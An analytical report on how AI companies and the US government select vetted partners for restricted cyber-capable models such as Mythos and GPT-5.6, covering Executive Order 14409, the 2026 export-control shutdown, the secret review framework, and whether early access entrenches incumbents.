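Google gave more detail in September, when it launched the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the priority groups as governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology companies whose software many others rely on. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track who uses it and may not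 resell it.

Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google points non-customers towards becoming customers. A hospital that uses Amazon's cloud may therefore have to open a Google Cloud account to get Google's help against hackers.

On 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, only to selected defenders in Fairwind. It had the highest score of any model on an independent index of AI abilities, so developers and businesses also wanted it for work unrelated to security. Google said it would release the model widely "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback and improving the safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It announced the general release on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

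The exclusive window lasted 13 days, about as long as a serious open-source flaw takes to patch on average, according to Anthropic's figures. Defenders could therefore have repaired some of the flaws they found in the first days but few of those they found later. The delay makes more sense as a final test of the safeguards, the reason Google gave, than as a head start for defenders.

### How the programmes compare

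| Programme | Who chooses | Published criteria | Size | Duration | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government | Harm from an attack; security requirements | About 50 organisations in April, 200 after the June expansion | Since April 2026, with no closing date | No procedure announced at launch or in June |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Detailed evidence for each tier | Open to applicants | Mythos models since October 2026 | New application after seven days |
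| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, wider benefit | Open to applicants; 16 vendors announced as partners in August | Since February 2026 | Support for approved users' blocked requests |
| Fairwind Program | Google | Priority groups, background checks, security terms | More than 650 partners at launch | Since September 2026 | Reply promised to eligible applicants |
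| Early release of Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Membership of Fairwind, then Google's selection | Some Fairwind partners | 13 days | General release |

Anthropic's current programme has the clearest criteria, so a rejected applicant can at least check its evidence against them. None of the companies describes a way to appeal to an independent reviewer.

An independent check would be useful because the AI companies have business ties to many of the organisations they choose. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it, Nvidia has agreed to invest in it, and Google and Microsoft compete with it in AI. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, so those three companies could earn money from the programme as well as take part in it.

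These ties don't show that Anthropic favored its friends. Almost any list of critical software companies would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic gave the model to Google even though Google is a direct rival. The effect on the partners' smaller competitors is a bigger worry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview months before a small security firm could apply for a Mythos model. Even if Anthropic had good security reasons for every choice, it could still have given its partners a commercial advantage.

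### Who was left out

Anthropic answered some of the complaints in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest danger comes from letting people prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches can't easily use the model for attacks. Anthropic therefore made Mythos 5 scans available in Claude Security and began working with security companies to build the model into their products.

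This works well for a hospital that only wants its software fixed, but less well for a small security firm, whose customers can now get Mythos-based help from a larger competitor. The firm can apply to offer its own service, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, but the larger vendors had a head start.

Open-source maintainers have received more help since the spring, when curl's lead developer waited weeks for access. Individual maintainers can now apply for Defense Access. Anthropic has created a $35 million fund for open-source security, which pays in credits for using Claude. Credits won't give volunteers more time, but some of the money is for automating repairs, which might. OpenAI works with the security company Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which helps projects turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl and Python, according to ITPro's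 *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

Small organisations may gain little from access alone. *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that local governments, small firms and individuals may lack the expertise or staff to respond even when good defensive tools exist. The researchers who proposed differential access wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where they were needed most. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to lead because they consider the companies' programmes important but too limited.

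OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support over six months, with priority for defenders with few resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). Google's charity has put $36 million into 35 clinics that have given free security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities. The clinics supply people as well as software, so they come closer to what the critics asked for.

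Foreign governments have had a harder time getting access than American ones. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend Glasswing much further around the world, and its current terms include a way for government teams that test their own systems to get access. Google lists national cyber authorities among Fairwind's priority groups. But a foreign agency that satisfies Anthropic can still lose access if the US government objects. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that, after the June shutdown, the US first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders.

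## What happened when the US government began choosing the partners?

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided who could use their restricted models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then asked OpenAI to release a new one only to customers that officials had approved. By August the government had written a framework for reviewing models before release, but it has shown the framework only to selected companies. No federal law requires a developer to get approval for a new model. The administration says the process is voluntary, but several analysts say it works like a licensing system.

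### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a three-step process.

1. Officials develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
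2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners, who get the model early.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner. Its only guidance is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a big bank, a chip company or a rural hospital could all qualify. Another part of the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for that help, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

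In the order, the 30 days come before the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit the time between the partners' access and everyone else's, so partners could have a covered model to themselves for a week or a year.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but this doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a law to base it on, and the order doesn't invoke one. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so an organisation that officials leave off the list can't use it to sue them.

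A voluntary process has its own security problems. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the US, including those who worked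 for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers, had raised concerns about jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

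Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

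A broad jailbreak would have been dangerous because it could have given any Fable user the hacking abilities that Anthropic kept for vetted organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether this jailbreak was close to being that broad. The government's letter gave no details of the technique, and the fullest public account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play it down. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the government cut off Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access to those abilities. The fear of foreign intelligence services better explains the Mythos cutoff, since a spy might get into a vetted user's account.

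On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own.

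### The legal basis for the controls

Lutnick relied on export control law rather than the executive order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the first letter cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology away from foreign military intelligence services.

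Both parts of the Commerce Department's approach were new. It treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its advice since 2009 on remote access to cloud services. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

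Mayer Brown accepts that public facts, including the models' reported capabilities, gave some basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services. But it calls a licence requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal authority. The controls lasted only 18 days, less time than a court would normally need to decide whether they were lawful.

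### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The US government intervened with OpenAI two weeks after it did so with Anthropic. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to release the model in stages. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

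About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's executives couldn't explain how officials decided. They told reporters that the company simply sent the government a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

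OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI went along with the government's request because it considered this the best way to get to a wide release within weeks.

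OpenAI's own results partly support the government's request. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking test while producing only a third as much text. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, so it was reasonable to ask OpenAI for similar caution. OpenAI replied that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

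The case for restricting the two cheaper versions was weaker. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. But it also reported strong improvements in hacking ability for all three, so officials may have had a reason to include Terra, though they haven't given one.

During the preview, a testing centre in the Commerce Department examined the models while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide launch, which followed the next day. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

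The exclusive window had lasted 13 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Thirteen days is fairly quick, but nobody outside the talks can judge whether the process was fair without knowing what OpenAI changed or what standard officials applied.

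### The July reports on partner lists

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says both companies needed government approval for the partner lists in their cybersecurity programmes, including Project Glasswing. The White House again said participation was voluntary.

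CNBC's sources linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But according to Quartz (2026), CNBC described Gold Eagle as a central body with authority to choose which partners get new models. The order doesn't give the clearinghouse that authority, and leaves the choice of partners to a framework that officials were still writing.

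### A framework for invited companies

Officials finished the framework around the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August they went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The companies present agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House decided not to publish it, so companies that weren't invited had to rely on leaks to learn its contents.

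People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, so no single office would control it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

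These are sensible precautions against theft. The vague definition is a bigger problem for a company trying to work out whether the framework applies to it. The export rules for chips, with their published performance limits, are much more precise.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Organisations outside the partner list can therefore still get capable AI that officials don't screen. The exclusion also weakens the security argument, because holding back a covered model will achieve little if an open-weight one becomes as good at hacking.

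Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The order doesn't require this secrecy. It classifies the test and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that it doesn't classify the framework.

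By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but companies were confused about how to get it. Unlike Anthropic, the government has published no criteria or application form.

### The lawsuit over the records

The fullest official information about the partner list has come from a lawsuit. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argued that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies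 could release products and which customers could use them. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

In September, Protect Democracy received an early response that ran to 132 pages but revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms of Gold Eagle, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the whole arrangement.

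On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found on these subjects. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes that list and describes three kinds of record.

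| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages help settle the dispute about who chose the partners. In its own list, the government describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. It also says that officials derived the names from confidential customer lists, which fits OpenAI's account of sending in a list and getting feedback. So companies proposed customers and officials decided which to clear. This contradicts any claim that the companies alone chose the early users, though a company could still have been free to release its model to everyone.

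Officials sent the first message five weeks before they finished the framework, so they were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules for doing it.

The government says it is withholding the framework and the partners' names mainly because disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also says the customer lists are commercially confidential. These arguments partly justify withholding the names, because a list of everyone with early access to a hacking model would show spies whom to target. But Anthropic named Glasswing's eleven launch partners in April, so it must be possible to publish some names. The case for withholding the selection criteria is weaker. The government could tell companies what security they need and how to apply without identifying anyone or revealing how its classified test works.

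In early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were good enough.

### Is this de facto licensing?

Under de facto licensing, companies need government approval in practice although no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had defended the AI Diffusion Rule, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order had set up such a system for frontier models, whatever its text said. On 29 June the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). After the Fable shutdown, people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that it wasn't.

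The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have agreed to restrict GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

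| Question | What the order says | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need permission to release a model? | The order authorises no mandatory licensing | Anthropic withdrew two models under export controls, and OpenAI delayed a wide release at the government's request |
| Who chooses the early users? | The developer and the government together | Companies submitted customer lists and officials cleared partners |
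| How long can the exclusive window last? | No limit | 13 days for GPT-5.6 |
| What can a rejected organisation do? | The order gives it no right to sue | The government has published no appeal procedure |

The administration replies that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies choose whether to take part. This describes the order accurately, since a developer that ignored the framework would break none of its rules. The clearest test of whether the process is voluntary would be a developer refusing the government's request and releasing its model anyway, and OpenAI didn't try that.

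The term "de facto licensing" fitted Anthropic and OpenAI well in June and July. For Anthropic, the licensing requirement was explicit while the export controls lasted. The term fits less well for smaller developers, which the framework will probably leave out, and it doesn't fit open-weight models at all. It is harder to say how well the term describes the system since August, because the framework is secret and could be anything from a light consultation to a strict approval process. The withheld messages show only that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written in October, lists basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

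An informal system is also hard to challenge. A court can examine a government order to withdraw a model, but if the company agrees to a request instead, there may be nothing for the court to overturn, even if the company agreed because it feared an order.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have stopped Mythos. It worries mainly about abuse, such as the White House secretly making one political party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It doesn't allege that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting either one while the partner list and the reasons for decisions stay secret.

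### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts shows how quickly a company can lose official trust. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Even Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, questioned the Pentagon's "threatening" move, PBS reported.

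The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during an argument over contract terms. The US usually reserves that designation for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials wanted to use it. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation, Axios reported.

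Two courts have reached different results. In August a federal court in California, ruling on the government's parallel designation under a different law, found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

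The rulings concern separate designations, so the second didn't reverse the first. The California court found that the government had an unlawful motive. The appeals court's majority accepted that the risk the government described was real. Every developer can influence the models it builds and updates, so that risk isn't unique to Anthropic. If courts applied the majority's reasoning to other companies, the Pentagon would have wide discretion over which to exclude.

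On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. By then Anthropic and the government were jointly reviewing applications for the top tier of access to Mythos 5.2, while the Pentagon still classed the company as a risk.

The designation punished an AI supplier, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials would treat a trusted partner that fell out with them. A partner would have less protection in one respect: Anthropic could challenge a formal designation in court, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June let the Commerce Department change the list of approved Mythos users at any time.

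## Can a vetted group turn early access into a lasting advantage?

An approved organisation gets a better AI model before its competitors. That lead becomes entrenchment only if the organisation can use it to keep others behind after the security reason for the restriction has gone. Partners could release products and research earlier, learn more from using the models, or absorb compliance costs that small firms can't. They could also help write the rules, or stay silent about bad ones for fear of losing access. No public study appears to have measured how early access affected partners' revenue or market share, so most of the evidence on these five routes is indirect.

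### Earlier products and research

A security company with early access to a model can offer a better service than its competitors. The advantage lasts only if customers stay after competitors get the same model, and long contracts are one reason they might.

Suppose customers sign three-year contracts, and an equal number come up for renewal each month. A partner with a three-month lead could win at most 3/36 of the market, about 8%, before its competitors caught up. With a 13-day lead, it could win about 1%. But partners who were always ahead could win every contract as it came up for renewal, and would have the whole market in three years.

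A short lead in research can produce a much longer advantage. A company that files for a patent a week before its competitor may be able to stop the competitor from using the invention for up to 20 years.

Partner status seems to have some marketing value. TrendAI (2026), the business security arm of Trend Micro, announced its place in Project Glasswing in a press release the day after Anthropic expanded the programme. The press release doesn't show that any customer switched, though. Anthropic's current terms also limit this advantage, because a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to customers.

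The developer may have its own reason to keep the group small. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI and also sells a product that competes with its customers' products. If the company gives those customers worse service, it gains some of their users but loses some of its access fees.

Say a rival's product has 100 users, and the developer collects $20 a year in fees for each. The developer would earn $100 a year from each user who switched to its own product. If withholding its best model ruined the rival's product and 30 users switched, the developer would gain $3,000 and lose $2,000 in fees. If only 15 switched, it would gain $1,500 and still lose $2,000, so it would do better to supply the rival.

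Besanson extended the model to Glasswing and concluded that withholding a whole class of AI model brings longer-lasting profits than slowing down a rival's service, because competition among ordinary AI models doesn't erode them. Anthropic may have this motive, because it sells Mythos scans through its own product, Claude Security. But Besanson's model has only one dominant supplier, and some of its inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell similar AI models, so a customer rejected by one may be able to buy from another.

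### Learning and data from use

Partners also get better at using the models. Anthropic reported in May that most of its first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

This experience gives partners a lasting advantage only if it carries over to the next model and outsiders can't copy it. Some of it has already spread. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had used, including reusable instructions and a program for running scans. Cisco published the specification for its own system. Outsiders could use these with a public model, though they couldn't practise on Mythos Preview.

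Developers may learn more from early access than their partners do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in one technical area by training their models directly on users' feedback. A company that publishes its weights can't see most of what people do with them. If the prediction is right, the advantage would go mainly to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and would do little to help one bank compete with another. Anthropic keeps vetted customers' data for safety monitoring, which is different from training on it.

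### Compliance costs

Suppose meeting the conditions for approval costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $10 million.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons argues that established companies can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than start-ups, and warns that approval rules can become a "competitive moat" that protects the established companies. Standard requirements would also make products more alike, leaving newcomers fewer ways to compete.

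Lyons wrote about a mandatory system in May, before the executive order. He praised Project Glasswing as the better alternative because Anthropic had restricted Mythos without waiting for the government. So he was objecting to government approval of models, not to vetted partners as such. His objection became more relevant in June, when the government started approving the partners too.

No developer or agency has published what approval costs, but the cost is probably modest for most users. Anthropic aims to decide on basic-tier applications in two days, although the background checks and dedicated devices required for the upper tiers would be a bigger burden for a small firm. Developers face a bigger burden than users because they have to keep a model in a high-security environment during a 30-day review. A start-up with a year's funding left would spend a twelfth of it while waiting.

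The government's framework will probably leave out most small developers, which protects them from these costs. The exception is a small company that has just reached the frontier, which is the kind most likely to challenge the leaders.

### A hand in writing the rules

Companies that help write the rules may favour themselves, particularly if nobody outside can read the finished rules. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath argues that both the companies and the officials have reasons to like this arrangement.

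In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath notes that the administration had no legal authority to license AI models. If the leading companies cooperate anyway, officials gain control over who gets the most advanced AI, and can use that control to reward allies and punish opponents. The companies get the government's endorsement as trustworthy and a way to keep out competitors. As long as they are confident of their influence, they may prefer informal decisions to a comprehensive law. Heath calls a government organised around such controls a "chokepoint state", building on Farrell and Newman's idea of the chokepoint effect.

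The executive order's wording gives Heath some support. The order tells officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

Officials later used their discretion, much as Heath expected in June, but it is less clear whether the companies gained from it. The government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI said that such an approval process shouldn't become the default. A company can dislike a particular decision and still prefer the system to a strict law, but both cases make it harder to believe that the leading developers all welcomed the arrangement. Heath also thought that officials and a developer might keep a model within a small group indefinitely, but the public got GPT-5.6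 after 13 days.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that secrecy put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. They wrote that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and entrench the largest labs' models.

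A company that knows the rules can build a suitable secure environment and allow time for the review in its launch plans, while a start-up that hasn't seen them can't tell whether its model is covered. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same point as the coalition seeking the framework's release.

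Secrecy could also weaken security. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worried companies that missed the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

The coalition warned of what might happen, and nobody has produced a rule that insiders wrote to shut out a competitor, though the secrecy would make such a rule hard to find. But the framework doesn't restrict open-weight models after release. This is one of its few known terms, and closed developers trying to protect themselves would hardly have asked for it.

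### Fear of losing access

Suppose a hospital supplier with early access thinks the selection process is unfair. If it complains, it could lose access to a model that its competitors still have, so it may keep quiet. If other partners do the same, officials will hear complaints mainly from organisations they turned down, and may dismiss them as resentment.

Those who control access have the power to punish critics. The Commerce Department reserved the right to change its list of Mythos 5 users at any time, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a dispute with the government can hurt a company.

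Competition between AI companies may increase the government's power over each of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government has leverage over its suppliers only when several are capable, because it can then threaten to drop any one of them. The paper presents this as a way to hold suppliers accountable, but the same threat could discourage them from criticising officials.

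It is hard to tell whether fear has silenced anyone, because outsiders can't count the complaints that partners chose not to make. OpenAI openly criticised the approval process in June while its own release still depended on it, and the wide launch went ahead anyway. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly backed Anthropic that month. But the government can replace a small partner much more easily than it can replace OpenAI, so small partners have more reason to be careful.

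This route protects the gatekeepers more than the partners, because it would keep a bad selection process in place even if the partners gained little.

### How much of the time are partners ahead?

A single early release matters less than a series of them. Suppose a better model appears every T months and partners get each one L months before everyone else. They are ahead for L months after each release and level until the next one, so they are ahead L/T of the time. If L is 1 and T is 4, that is 25%.

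If each early-access window lasts at least as long as the time between new models, outsiders are always at least one model behind, even though every window closes. Suppose the window lasts three months and a new model comes out every two. Partners get model A at the start, model B in month 2 and model C in month 4. Outsiders get model A in month 3, when partners have already had model B for a month. They get model B in month 5, by which time partners have model C.

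Besides the exclusive windows already mentioned for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon, there was a third for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

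| Model | Exclusive window (L) | Time between models (T) | Share of time partners are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 57–86 days after GPT-5.5, which came out in April | 15–23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 13 days each | 28 days | 46% |
| Mythos models, for the hacking abilities that Fable blocks | About eight months so far | 69–84 days | 100% |

All three short windows lasted 13 days, but Google's partners were ahead for two to three times as much of the time as OpenAI's because Google's two models came out close together. Two releases aren't enough to establish a trend, and Google may slow down. But more frequent releases would keep partners ahead for more of the time even if windows stayed the same length. With a 13-day window, partners are ahead 25% of the time if a new model comes out every 52 days, 50% if one comes out every 26 days, and all of the time if one comes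 out every 13 days.

A fixed early-access window is therefore a weak safeguard when AI is progressing quickly. If a new model came out every 28 days, the window would have to be less than three days for partners to have a newer model than everyone else only 10% of the time.

The government's own early access, which can last up to 30 days, raises the same issue. If a developer submitted a covered model every 28 days and officials used the full 30, the government would always have a newer model than the partners.

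The formula can overstate the lead, because outsiders may have a good alternative from another company. Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of AI abilities, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, scored 169. Google's partners therefore gained little from early access to Argon for many tasks. Carbon gave them a more meaningful lead because it topped an independent index.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so vetted users have no lead in most work. They have a permanent lead only in areas where Fable's safeguards get in the way. Even there, their lead over users of other companies' models may be small. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165, while GPT-5.5, which anyone could use with its normal safeguards, scored 162. Mythos Preview led by more on other tests.

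### Growing partner lists and short restrictions

AI companies have also given access to many of the organisations they first left out. Glasswing quadrupled in two months, and security teams can now apply for access to Mythos models. Some of the government's restrictions also ended quickly, and Fable 5 returned to the public after 19 days.

These facts are hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the group small. Each new partner also makes membership less valuable to existing partners, because they lose their lead over the newcomer.

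But a longer list of vetted partners helps only the organisations on it. In June Anthropic was working towards a general release of Mythos-level abilities, but said it didn't have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. Six months later, the strongest hacking abilities are still available only to vetted users.

Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage over attackers. If most defenders remain outside the programme, it could also give those inside a permanent advantage over the rest, though Anthropic's goal doesn't require that.

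### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give outsiders something no gatekeeper can take back. The later they arrive, the longer the vetted group keeps its lead.

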